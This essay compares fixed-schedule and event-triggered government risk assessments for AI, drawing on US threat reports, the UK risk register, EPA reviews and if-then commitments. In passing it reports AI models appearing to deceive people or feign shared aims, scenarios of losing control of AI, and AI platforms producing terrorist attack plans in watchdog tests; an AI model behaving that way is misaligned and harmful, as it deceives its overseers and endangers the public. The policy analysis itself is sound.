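# Fixed-cadence versus event-triggered government risk assessments for fast-moving technology

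## What a government risk assessment is and what sets one going

A government risk assessment is a document in which officials set down what could harm a country, how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. A *fixed-cadence assessment* is due at set intervals, whether or not much has changed. For example, the US intelligence agencies must send Congress a public Annual Threat Assessment every year. An *event-triggered assessment* begins when a stated condition is met, such as a reactor leaking or an AI model passing a test that earlier models failed. A government loses little by picking the wrong method for a hazard that changes slowly, such as river flooding. But when a technology changes from month to month, the method largely determines whether the assessment ministers read is up to date.

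### What an assessment contains, and who uses it

Britain's National Risk Register shows the parts of an assessment. It is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment, and the latest edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026*, came out on 14 July 2026. It covers 95 risks. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), a companion for new readers, explains the method. For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event after excluding highly unlikely extremes. They then score its likelihood from 1 (a chance below 0.2%) to 5 (above 25%) and its impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). They assess likelihood over five years for accidents and natural hazards but only two for attacks, because malicious threats can change much more quickly. The impact score takes in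 seven kinds of harm, from deaths and injuries to damage to the international order. A pandemic from an unknown pathogen scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, on the assumption that up to half the population falls ill.

Officials leave very unlikely events out of the classified assessment. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published the criteria for inclusion in an earlier version. Officials generally needed evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that the event would happen in the next year. For attacks, they could instead rely on credible evidence that someone had the intent and the capability, and that the country was vulnerable.

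American analysts mostly use words where the British use percentages. The *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which heads the US intelligence agencies. It says that Chinese officials "probably" fear a planned US missile shield, and that China, Russia and North Korea will "almost certainly" keep improving their missiles. Under ODNI's analytic standards, analysts choose from a seven-step scale from "almost no chance" to "almost certain", and they should explain what makes them unsure.

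These rules exist partly because of a notorious failure. In October 2002 the agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate (a formal joint judgement on one question) about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The National Intelligence University, the agencies' own college, calls that analysis flawed and counts it among the Estimates that used confidence language without explaining it. Two years later Congress ordered checks on whether intelligence products "properly caveat" their uncertainties. But the AI section of the 2026 threat assessment, about a page long, contains no term from the likelihood scale. Its main forecast, that AI's impact on all industries "will increase during the coming years", would be hard to prove wrong.

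Other assessors break risk down further. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Converging Risks* (2026), uses a formula familiar in national security work:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat covers the people who might do harm, what they want and what they can do. Vulnerability is the weakness they would exploit, and consequence is the damage that follows. Because risk is the product of the three, it is low when a determined attacker has no weakness to exploit, or when nobody wants to exploit a weakness that exists. The Federation, a think tank, argues that AI may raise all three terms at once. If so, an analyst who tracks only what the newest models can do will miss part of the change.

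Civil servants and intelligence analysts usually write the assessments. ODNI's National Intelligence Council drafts the American one with all the intelligence agencies. In Britain the work is spread more widely. Each risk belongs to a department or other public body, which scores it, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which covers the 2023 register. The people scoring a risk therefore know the subject, but their own preparations may also be in question. Panels from industry, universities, charities and local areas then review the scores.

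The readers are a more mixed group. Gabbard (2026), then the director of national intelligence, presented the American report to senators alongside the heads of the CIA, the FBI and two other agencies. The report is also meant for military commanders, the police and the public. The British register is for people who plan for emergencies in government, companies and voluntary groups. Like the American report, it doesn't order anyone to act, but it informs decisions about national stockpiles and response teams and, less directly, about whether a hospital or a data centre has a working backup generator.

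### Monitoring, assessing and acting

In its *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026), the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence described the core challenge for US intelligence as being able to "detect, analyze, and disrupt" threats. Those verbs name three different jobs. Monitoring is the steady collection of facts, such as hospital admissions, attempted break-ins on government networks or the test scores of new AI models. Assessing means judging what the facts add up to. Acting means taking a practical step, such as closing a port, buying vaccine or forbidding a sale.

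A British example shows what the middle job adds. In the 2026 register, the UK government raised the impact score for a loss of drinking water to 5, the maximum. It said further analysis had indicated much more significant effects on essential services than officials had expected. This finding didn't depend on an actual water failure, and even perfect monitoring of pipes and pumps would not have produced it, because it concerned how losing water would affect schools, hospitals and care homes.

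Monitoring can also wrongly replace the other two jobs. The Federation of American Scientists wants governments to track many AI indicators, from chip production to the share of AI research done by AI, but warns that the system risks becoming "dashboard theater" if nobody uses the indicators to make policy.

### Three ways an assessment starts

The simplest reason a government begins a risk assessment is that a law sets a due date. Congress requires the Annual Threat Assessment by the first Monday in February each year, though the 2026 edition appeared six weeks after that date.

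An assessment can also start when a stated condition is met. The *trigger* is that condition together with a rule for deciding whether it has been met. Without the rule, people will disagree about whether the condition has been met. President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), includes both. The condition is a *capability threshold*, a trigger based on a measured model capability, in this case in cyber operations. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides whether a model meets the threshold. Developers of a model above it can then give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, so in practice a developer also has to come forward.

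Finally, a minister or legislature can request an assessment. In November 1991, as the Soviet bloc was breaking up, Congress set up a commission to assess what role nuclear weapons should play in American strategy. According to a note in the U.S. Code, the commission had to report by 1 May 1993 and then disband. An assessment requested this way fits the question closely, but it happens only if someone in authority thinks to ask.

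Governments often combine fixed schedules with event triggers. The UK government announced in *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) that its classified assessment had become a "dynamic" process in which officials reassess risks more regularly. It updates the public register at what it calls "appropriate intervals". The last two editions came out 18 months apart, in January 2025 and July 2026. A government that keeps a firm schedule can also publish an *interim update*, a short assessment released between two full editions.

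An assessment doesn't commit a government to a particular response, whatever prompted it. Trump's order states that nothing in its section on frontier models, the most advanced ones, authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing them. If crossing a threshold leads only to a closer look, a government can set the threshold low, because a needless assessment takes up only some analysts' time and inconveniences a company. If crossing it leads to a ban, companies have a reason to keep their models' scores down and officials have a reason to set the threshold high. It is less certain that assessment and restriction will stay separate under pressure. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, already describes the American arrangement in his title as "de facto" licensing.

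### Age, production time, misses and false alarms

A few measures help in comparing schedules with triggers. The *age* of an assessment is the time since its authors last added information. The 2026 Annual Threat Assessment includes information up to 14 March, so it was 266 days old on 5 December 2026. *Production time* is the time between that last addition and delivery to the reader. It was four days for the same report, since ODNI announced its publication on 18 March in *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026).

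Four days is fast, but it makes the report look a little more current than it is. A closing date shows only how recent the newest fact is, and the rest may be much older. The ODNI report included a cyberattack on an American medical technology company that a group with links to Iran claimed on 11 March, but its count of the world's armed conflicts was for 2024, and its figure for deaths from synthetic opioids covered the 12 months to September 2025.

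A trigger can fail to start an assessment when the risk has changed, which is a *miss*, or start one when the risk has not changed, which is a *false alarm*. Suppose a government uses a *compute threshold* and assesses every AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It would miss a smaller model that could break into power stations, and it would raise a false alarm over an enormous model that could do nothing its predecessors could not. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. At 10^25 operations, the government would catch more of the small, dangerous models but would also spend more of its time on harmless ones. Reducing both errors requires a condition that tracks the danger more closely.

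A *sunset clause* ends a duty, power or measure on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. The section of US law on the Annual Threat Assessment has no such clause. If Congress had asked for reports only "through 2030", the duty would lapse after that year unless Congress voted to extend it.

### Why AI strains the usual arrangement

AI is hard for governments to assess because developers release new models every few weeks, too fast for a yearly report to keep up. In April 2026, weeks after the American threat assessment closed, the AI company Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos Preview. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model can detect highly complicated software flaws and help to exploit them, and Anthropic says it has found thousands. The companies that build such models also hold most of the evidence about them. In August, an NSA official said the agency wants access to "all" AI models,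 as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, but its deputy director would not say which companies were taking part in the government's voluntary testing. By September, the government had finalised the framework for that testing but not published it, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026), so outsiders could not check what would trigger an assessment. Companies also often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, sometimes after the public has begun to use it. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that testing before release is not enough on its own.

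The UK has so far treated AI mainly as a slow-developing risk. The government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), a study of 26 medium- and long-term risks that is separate from the main risk register, lists AI alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance. This approach suits AI's gradual effects on jobs or public trust but is poorly suited to a sudden jump in its hacking ability. The government has partly allowed for this by requiring the officials responsible for each risk to show, at every update of the main register, how AI could make sudden emergencies worse. The technology department also keeps its own AI risk register, which includes scenarios where people lose control of AI systems, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* page.

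Whether a government should assess a fast-moving technology on a fixed schedule, in response to triggers, or through some mixture of the two depends largely on factual questions. These include how quickly a yearly assessment goes out of date, how often recurring technology assessments have been right, and whether event-triggered assessments have been more accurate or come in time to be useful. Possible triggers for AI include computing power, measured capability, incidents and expert warnings, and someone has to decide whether each one has fired. Other questions are what happens to a threshold or reporting duty once the technology has changed, and whether sunset clauses have been a good way to deal with this.

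## The case for assessing on a fixed schedule

The simplest argument for fixed-cadence assessments is that they don't depend on somebody noticing an event and being willing to declare that it counts, as event-triggered assessments do. Officials therefore look again even in a year when nothing much seems to have happened. Supporters also value the routine. Officials who owe a report on a known date can't put it off without somebody asking where it is. Readers can compare each edition with the last and look for slow changes that no single event would reveal, and agency heads have to defend their judgements before the legislature every year, including the years when they would rather not.

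### How a custom became a law

The Annual Threat Assessment is a good test of these claims because the public hearing that accompanies it depended on custom for 25 years, and then the custom failed. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report of the Select Committee on Intelligence United States Senate* (2021), senators had held an open hearing on worldwide threats every year since 1994 except 1999. In January 2019 Dan Coats, then director of national intelligence, told them that North Korea was unlikely to give up all its nuclear weapons. This contradicted President Trump, as The Hill's *Intel heads to resume worldwide threats hearing scrapped under Trump* recounts, and he complained in public.

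The next year the agencies reportedly asked lawmakers to drop the public session to avoid having their chiefs disagree with the president on camera, according to The Week's *U.S. intelligence chiefs reportedly want to scrap their public global threat testimony*. By July the new director, John Ratcliffe, was offering to read a prepared statement in public but take questions only in private, Responsible Statecraft (2020) reported. No hearing took place that year. The Senate Intelligence Committee blamed scheduling conflicts, repeated claims that witnesses were unavailable and "an apparent general reluctance" to discuss threat assessments publicly. Because no law set a date, officials could keep postponing the hearing until the year ended, without having to announce a cancellation.

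Congress then made the custom a legal requirement in section 617 of the intelligence act for fiscal year 2021, which Trump signed as part of a larger spending law on 27 December 2020. Lawmakers required public appearances because of the missing hearing, according to a report carried by the Californian broadcaster KION. The House Intelligence Committee's *House Report 116-565* (2020) gives another motive, presenting the yearly briefing as one of several ways to draw attention to "non-traditional threats", such as climate change and pandemics.

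Under the U.S. Code, the director must send the report to the intelligence and armed services committees of both chambers by the February deadline. The report must be unclassified, with a classified annex only where the agencies need to protect sources and methods. If the committees ask, the director and other agency heads must testify publicly. The negotiators' explanation in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021* makes clear that a request from one committee is enough, which matters when different parties control the House and the Senate. The same act required a yearly report on corruption among senior Chinese officials only through 2025, but it set no end date for this report.

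Some evidence suggests that the law changed behaviour. Hearings resumed in April 2021. Trump's officials had stayed away in 2020, but his second-term officials published the assessment and testified in both 2025 and 2026. This comparison is rough because the officials were different. The think tank CSIS (the Center for Strategic and International Studies) notes in *What Happened at the Trump Administration's Annual Threat Assessment Hearing?* that three of the five agency heads who testified in 2025 were new political appointees. They may have had less reason than Coats to fear a clash with the president.

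The 2025 hearing also had an unplanned benefit. The day before it, a journalist revealed that senior officials had accidentally included him in a group chat about military strikes in Yemen. Two members of the chat, Ratcliffe (by then head of the CIA) and Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, were already due before the Senate, so they had to answer for it the next day. But as a result, senators spent little time on the assessment itself. According to CSIS, only two of the 15 asked about Ukraine.

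### What a run of editions can show

Because the report appears every year in much the same form, readers can see when the agencies change how they present an issue. CSIS compared the Russia sections of the 2024 and 2025 editions. The 2024 section opened with the damage done by Russia's "war of aggression" in Ukraine, while the 2025 section opened with Russia's own view of the war as "a proxy conflict with the West". CSIS judged that all the statements it compared were true in both years, and that the agencies had changed only which ones they included. Readers could notice that change only by comparing the two editions. When a government writes an assessment once, after an accident or at a minister's request, they have no earlier edition to compare it with.

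The best evidence that scheduled reviews catch slow change comes from air pollution regulation. The Clean Air Act requires the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits on six common pollutants every five years. According to *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010), EPA research staff first compile the scientific evidence on how a pollutant affects people, and a committee of outside scientists checks that the compilation is sound and up to date. Policy officials consider whether to recommend a different limit only after that check.

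Scheduled reviews changed what the government thought was dangerous about soot and dust. Regulators first worried about visible black smoke and measured all particles suspended in the air. Later studies tied illness most strongly to the smaller particles, so the EPA moved its limit to particles under 10 micrometres across and then to those under 2.5. No disaster revealed this danger, so a trigger based on accidents would probably never have prompted a review. By the figures that McCray and colleagues cite, particle controls produced roughly two-thirds of the measured benefits of all US regulation (about 90% of the three-quarters attributed to Clean Air Act rules), though they warn that such estimates are very uncertain.

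McCray and colleagues also argue that a known review date encourages people to gather evidence. If everyone regards a decision as permanent, few will pay for research that might overturn it. With the next particle review scheduled, Congress gave the EPA more research money than it had asked for, and a ten-year programme focused its work on the coming reviews. This advantage is smaller for a technology like AI, because a study that takes several years may describe models that nobody uses any more.

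Scheduled assessments catch slow change only if the interval between them suits the hazard, and governments may not find the right interval until something goes wrong. Months into the Covid-19 pandemic, Congress changed a reporting duty on infectious disease from every five years to every year, in the same 2020 law that made the threat assessment compulsory.

### A yearly assessment of AI and terrorism

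The *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025), a bill now before Congress, would apply the same method to AI. It would require the secretary of homeland security to assess how terrorists use generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, video and similar material. The first report would be due within a year of the bill becoming law, and five more would follow, one each year. Each report would analyse incidents from the preceding calendar year and recommend countermeasures. The department would publish the unclassified part and brief congressional committees within 30 days.

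The bill's sponsors defend it as a way to get ahead of the threat. August Pfluger, the Texas Republican who wrote it, told the House that "our response cannot be reactive" (Congressional Record, 2025). He said that ISIS and al-Qaida were already training members to use AI and producing convincing propaganda with it. Dan Goldman, a New York Democrat, called the bill common sense, and nobody spoke against it.

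The House passed the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act by voice vote on 19 November 2025, after a committee had backed it 21 to 0. The bill reached the Senate's homeland security committee the next day (LegiScan, *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act*, 2025). Senator Rick Scott of Florida introduced a matching bill in June 2026, which went to the same committee, and both were still there in September.

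In the Office of Senator Rick Scott's *Sen. Rick Scott Introduces Legislation to Track Terrorist Organizations* (2026), Pfluger warns of "how quickly threats can evolve", but the bill's reporting timetable is much slower. If the bill became law on 1 December 2026, the first report would be due by 1 December 2027 and would have to cover incidents in 2026. If a terrorist group used AI to work on a chemical weapon on 1 January 2027, the incident would belong in the second report, due by 1 December 2028. The department could therefore take 23 months to tell Congress. It could take 11 months to report even an incident on the last day of 2027.

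Part of this delay is accidental, because the deadline depends on the day the president signs the bill, while the period each report covers always ends on 31 December. If the president signed on 1 February, the longest wait would fall from 23 months to 13. Congress could get the same result by setting a deadline early in the year, as it did for the Annual Threat Assessment.

These are outer limits, so the department could report early. The bill sets out what each assessment must include, but it doesn't forbid newer material or stop officials from warning Congress about a serious incident immediately. But the argument for a legal duty is that it binds officials who would otherwise do little, and they are the most likely to use all the time the law allows. The sponsors' approach also doesn't match their aim, because a count of last year's incidents can reveal a trend but isn't much help in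 anticipating a method that no terrorist has tried yet.

### Whether a deadline gets the work done

The air-quality reviews are a fair test of the claim that setting a deadline gets the work done, because the law lets outsiders sue the EPA when it misses one. The results are poor. *NAAQS* (2026), a survey of the National Ambient Air Quality Standards by the law firm Jenner & Block, found that reviews for five of the six pollutants were overdue in April 2026. The due dates below are five years after each pollutant's last review.

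| Pollutant | Last review | Next review due | Years late in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | 2020 | 2025 | 1 |
| Sulphur dioxide | 2019 | 2024 | 2 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 2018 | 2023 | 3 |
| Lead | 2016 | 2021 | 5 |
| Carbon monoxide | 2011 | 2016 | 10 |

The EPA has long missed deadlines. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The EPA's Dereliction of Duty* examined more than 1,000 Clean Air Act deadlines of all kinds and found that the agency had missed 84% of them, by an average of 4.3 years. The institute is a think tank hostile to the EPA, but McCray and colleagues, who admire the air-quality programme, also report that the agency began several reviews only after lawsuits and court orders. For example, the January 2013 particle limit came more than six years after the previous review, and partly in response to a court order, according to Esworthy (2015), in *Air Quality*.

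As of 2026, environmental groups have stopped suing over late reviews. According to Jenner & Block, they would rather have a late review than one by an administration whose conclusions they expect to dislike. A legal deadline therefore has little force unless someone wants the review enough to sue for it.

Officials can also meet a deadline by doing less. The Congressional Research Service's *Ozone and Particulate Matter Air Standards* (2020) notes that in 2018 the EPA announced ways to speed up its reviews while disbanding a scientific panel of the kind that had long advised its staff. In 2020 it finished the ozone review on time and left the limit unchanged. A House bill, the U.S. Congress' *Air Quality Standards Implementation Act of 2024* (2024), would have lengthened the review interval to ten years. That might be reasonable for air pollution, where McCray and colleagues thought a longer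 cycle could be adequate, but it would not solve the problem of late reports on a technology that changes every few weeks.

By the standards of American government, the air-quality programme is nevertheless a success. McCray and colleagues found 32 federal programmes and orders for reviewing existing rules, some covering a whole agency or the whole government. They judged that in five of these, officials had carried out the review, made substantive changes to rules, and combined a prior commitment to review with fresh evidence. The other 27 included six promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that officials had kept any of them.

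Not all of the five that passed support fixed schedules, either. Only the air-quality reviews had a fixed interval in law. Aviation safety depended on investigators who examine each accident, and drug safety on reports of side effects after a medicine went on sale. Expert panels updated human nutrition standards about every five years until their core funding ended in 1995, and after that only when someone could find sponsors. Reviews of animal nutrition also lost their regular schedule and came to depend on sponsors.

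The survey probably slightly understates how well scheduled assessment works. It was informal, so some programmes that the researchers couldn't confirm may have existed. It also tested whether rules changed, which an assessment can't guarantee. For instance, the highway safety agency published a series of studies on how well its old rules had worked, but its staff knew of no rule that had changed as a result. McCray and colleagues therefore excluded the agency, even though it had carried out the assessments.

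The researchers also noticed that no agency had volunteered in any of the successful cases. Congress designed the air-quality cycle and added it to a 1977 law at the last minute. Agency officials told the researchers that their budgets barely covered writing new rules, let alone reopening old ones. This supports the argument for putting a date in law, since few agencies will set one for themselves and keep to it.

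Officials can miss a deadline set by law, but they can't easily do it quietly. Congress had ordered the director of national intelligence to produce an unclassified report on the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, and in October 2020 the House Intelligence Committee complained that it had never arrived. The committee wanted to suspend some activities with Saudi Arabia until it did, but the public text of the final act contained only a statement that the director should reasonably have been able to produce it. The section on the Annual Threat Assessment also sets no penalty for a late edition, such as that of 2026. But because the committee now knows exactly what it is owed, it can complain publicly about a breach. That was harder in 2020, when the yearly hearing was only a tradition.

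Lawmakers have also found a simple way to keep agencies from skipping updates without telling anyone. On the day it passed the AI terrorism bill, the House debated another bill that would require a strategy for protecting schools from terrorism. According to the Congressional Record, the secretary of homeland security would update the strategy yearly through 2033 "if appropriate", and in any year without an update would have to certify to Congress that there was none. This would put an official on record as saying that nothing needed changing, though it wouldn't guarantee a careful review.

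### Whether a schedule keeps politics out

A compulsory report prevents officials from staying silent, but they can still choose what to leave out. Congress didn't specify which topics the Annual Threat Assessment must cover, even though the House committee had wanted the briefing partly to draw attention to climate change. The 2025 edition omitted climate change. Senator Angus King, an independent from Maine, said that all eleven earlier reports had included the subject and asked Gabbard, "Has climate change been solved?" She replied that she couldn't speak for past decisions and that the new edition focused on "direct threats to American safety", according to CSIS.

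The 2024 edition of the US annual threat assessment forecast that governments would probably use generative AI to repress their critics abroad, and intelligence chiefs spoke at that year's hearing about its use in election interference. The 2025 edition still mentioned Russian deepfakes. The 2026 edition gave AI far more prominence than either, yet Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) found no meaningful mention of disinformation or election interference in the assessment or at the hearing. The threat had not obviously gone away, since the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, had said a day earlier that AI had taken "cognitive warfare to the next level". Defense One also points out that the administration had been dismantling American efforts against misinformation. The omission fits that policy, although this doesn't prove that anyone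 ordered it.

Gabbard's answer to King deserves to be taken seriously, because assessors have to choose. If a report kept every threat it had ever mentioned, readers would soon be unable to tell which ones mattered most. In 2025 the agencies listed drug cartels first for the first time, citing 52,000 overdose deaths in a year, and many readers would call that a sensible change of priorities. But her answer doesn't explain why the report should drop a threat entirely, when one sentence could have told readers that the agencies now considered it less urgent.

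A better reply from supporters of schedules is that King could ask his question only because earlier editions existed and the law had required Gabbard to appear. If the agencies had written about threats only when they saw fit, nobody could have pointed to a gap. This is an advantage, but it depends on someone reading the old editions, and although King got an explanation, the agencies did not add a new chapter.

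Congress could go further and list the required topics in law, but such a list is hard to get right. The AI terrorism bill has one for incidents, which requires the analysis to cover extremist messaging and recruitment, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, published the results of covert tests on the four most-used AI platforms. Two produced plans for mass-casualty attacks with homemade bombs and two for attacks on the electrical grid with drones or firearms, each in under 12 hours (Mascaro 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*). If terrorists used AI to plan such attacks, neither kind of plot would clearly fall within the bill's list, although the department could discuss both under its general duty to assess the threat. In January 2027 Senator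 Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, who requested the tests, takes over the committee that holds both bills. A new Congress begins that month, and any bill that hasn't passed has to start again.

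## The case for triggers, and the case for combining them with a schedule

Most national risks change little between one assessment and the next, so supporters of event-triggered assessment think officials waste effort by reassessing all of them on a fixed date. Britain's 2025 risk register supports this view. It came out 17 months after the previous edition and listed only 11 key changes among its 89 risks. Three of these changed a score (the likelihood of disruption to oil trade routes, for example, rose from 2 to 3), and most of the others revised a scenario. A team that reassessed only those 11 would have had far more time for each. But it would first have needed to know which 11 to choose, so event-triggered assessment depends on good monitoring.

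A triggered assessment can also arrive in time to inform a decision. Congress could wait 23 months to hear about an incident under the AI terrorism bill, but Trump's June 2026 order allows officials to examine a powerful model before its wider release, when adding a safeguard is still fairly easy.

People also argue less about a condition if they agreed to it before they knew whom it would affect. Once a company has finished a model, it has customers waiting and a reason to find the test unfair. A written condition also gives officials a record of what alarmed them when they set it, which helps because people get used to new abilities. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (October 2025) that abilities that would have seemed startling a year earlier had become "footnotes in product updates".

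### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky first set out this argument in full in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). An if-then commitment is a promise that if an AI model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place, and that the developer will delay the model if those protections aren't ready. Karnofsky calls the capability a "tripwire". Because this capability threshold has a response already attached, it goes further than a trigger that only starts an assessment.

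His main example is the risk that a model could replace the human expert a would-be attacker now needs for chemical or biological weapons. Few people have that expertise, and very few of them want to kill anybody, but a capable model could advise anyone who asked.

The capability in the example is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Karnofsky suggests that "substantial" might mean more than 10%. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no deep knowledge of the subject.

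In response, the developer may release the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them, because anyone with the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that can't meet both conditions shouldn't release or even keep the model.

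It is hard to tell whether a model has reached the tripwire. The ideal experiment would give novices a laboratory and the model and count how many succeeded, but it would be too dangerous to run. Researchers can set laboratory tasks that use a harmless substitute, or have a human expert stand in for a future model, but these studies are slow and expensive. When Karnofsky wrote, developers mostly relied on simpler tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry. These are much easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is unlikely to be a dangerous adviser, but one that passes may not be dangerous either. Karnofsky therefore suggests leaving a buffer, so that the protections begin when tests show the capability is close.

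Three companies faced this uncertainty within about a year. According to Bengio and colleagues, Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus with stronger protections, OpenAI did the same for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and Google DeepMind did so for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. None of them could prove or rule out that its models made weapons easier to build. This is encouraging evidence for triggers, because the companies acted before the facts were settled. It is weaker evidence that the trigger conditions were precise, since each company wrote its own and judged for itself whether its model was close enough to meeting them.

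The idea has spread since 2024. When Karnofsky wrote, three developers had detailed policies of this kind and 16 companies had promised to produce something similar. Three months later, his *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) proposed six capabilities that might deserve advance commitments. The number of AI companies with risk management frameworks more than doubled in 2025, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, although it remains uncertain how well the frameworks work in practice. Karnofsky now helps to design Anthropic's version, according to *Holden Karnofsky*, a profile from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Trump's 2026 order brought a capability threshold into American government policy, but crossing it leads to no compulsory restriction.

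Critics doubt that triggers will be honoured once they are met. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists conditions that a cautious person might have written in 2020, such as a model that appears to deceive people or pretends to share their aims. The post argues that models have since met or nearly met all of these conditions, so companies ought to pause. Nobody had actually made these commitments, so the example can't show that companies break them. It does show how far people's sense of what is alarming can shift when nobody has written it down, which supports Karnofsky's position.

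Karnofsky acknowledges a more serious weakness. He doesn't expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and he thinks regulators should eventually be stricter than companies are with themselves. He also suggests that early commitments could include an escape clause, releasing a developer if a rival without such a commitment came close to building a more capable model. This is a reasonable protection for a careful company, but the commitment could then lapse when competition is fiercest.

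He also accepts that the method suits only some risks. It works best for sudden catastrophes that someone can foresee and prevent. It is poorly suited to harm that builds up through many small incidents, and it offers little protection against dangers nobody has thought of. Scheduled reviews handle both better, as American regulators' slow discovery of the harm done by fine particles suggests.

### A full report with updates in between

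Many people therefore want both a full report on a known date, which makes somebody look at everything, and interim updates when important evidence changes. The International AI Safety Report is a useful test of this combination because it began as a yearly report and added updates within months. Governments asked for the series at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. For the latest edition, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated an adviser, more than 100 experts contributed, and the writers had full control of the content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

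The first edition came out in January 2025. By October, Bengio and colleagues had decided that AI was advancing "far too fast for a single annual report". On the 15th, they published the first Key Update, which updated the assessment of what AI could do. At the start of the year, the best systems had correctly answered about 5% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by experts in more than 100 fields. By October they answered about 25%. Between January and August, the length of software task that the best systems could complete half the time grew from about 40 minutes to over two hours. Their first-attempt success rate at reproducing known software vulnerabilities rose from below 10% to almost 30% during 2025.

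The update also changed the explanation for the progress. Most of the gains had come from better training methods, without larger training runs. Anyone who had read only the January edition might still have been watching mainly for bigger models. The next full edition didn't appear until 3 February 2026, so the update gave readers this news 111 days earlier.

The second Key Update, published on 25 November 2025, covered technical safeguards and risk management (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025). Because this was a different subject, the update supplemented the October document rather than replacing it. The February edition then covered capabilities, risks and safeguards together, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

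The authors say that the speed of AI development made an early update necessary, but the dates suggest that the publication schedule mattered at least as much. They published nothing in the series for almost nine months, then two updates and a full edition in less than four months. Bengio called the October update a "bridge" to the full report, which was due before a summit in India in early 2026, in AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. He linked the November update to the same report and summit.

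The writers had good reason to aim for the summit, since ministers were more likely to read the report then. But "the field is moving fast" isn't a full trigger, because it doesn't specify how far the field must move before an update is due. If the writers had promised an update whenever the software task length doubled, they would have had to start work by August at the latest.

A looser arrangement also makes a lack of updates hard to interpret. *First key update* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, still reported only two updates since January 2025 after officials revised the page on 1 June 2026. A reader who finds no new update can't tell whether the evidence has barely changed or the authors have been busy. A certificate that no update was needed, like the one in the school security bill, would remove the doubt.

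### Britain's rolling assessment

Britain went further and changed its main assessment. In 2021 the Cabinet Office asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the method behind the 2019 National Security Risk Assessment, which officials revised every two years. The Academy's report, *Building resilience*, explains why one interval doesn't suit every risk. Flood risk changes more slowly than a two-year cycle, while cyber risk changes much faster, as it did when the pandemic suddenly moved office work online. The report recommends reviewing each risk according to need. It also proposes a trigger, under which a near miss or a major event, at home or abroad, should prompt a review of every related assessment.

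The UK government adopted much of this. In December 2023 it announced that it had moved to the "dynamic" process (UK government, 2023). In its reply to the Covid-19 Inquiry, it said that officials now update risk assessments several times a year, in response to new evidence or changes in the risks. It named the engineers' review as one reason for its reforms (UK government, 2025).

The new process still runs partly on a schedule. In a July 2025 progress report, the UK government (2025) described one "cycle" of updates earlier that year and another that had begun in June. Outside experts review the risks during these cycles, and it is easier to assemble a panel when everyone knows the date in advance. Ministers also still make a yearly statement to Parliament about risk and resilience. In practice, Britain replaced a long fixed cycle with shorter rounds and gave officials more freedom to reopen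 a risk.

The public has seen less of the improvement. After the 2023 edition, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, asked how the public register would keep up with a classified assessment under rolling review. The last two editions came 17 and 18 months after their predecessors. That is faster than when editions came out in 2017, 2020 and 2023, but not much faster than the two-year cycle the engineers thought too slow for cyber risk.

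In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security company, crashed computers around the world. The engineers wanted events like this to trigger a review. The minister's foreword to the January 2025 register mentioned the outage, but none of the 11 changes in that edition dealt with it. The July 2026 edition added "digital resilience failure", a new risk that draws on lessons from the outage, according to Defence Online (2026). Officials may have changed the classified assessment much earlier, but a hospital or small company that relied on the public register waited two years, the length of the old cycle.

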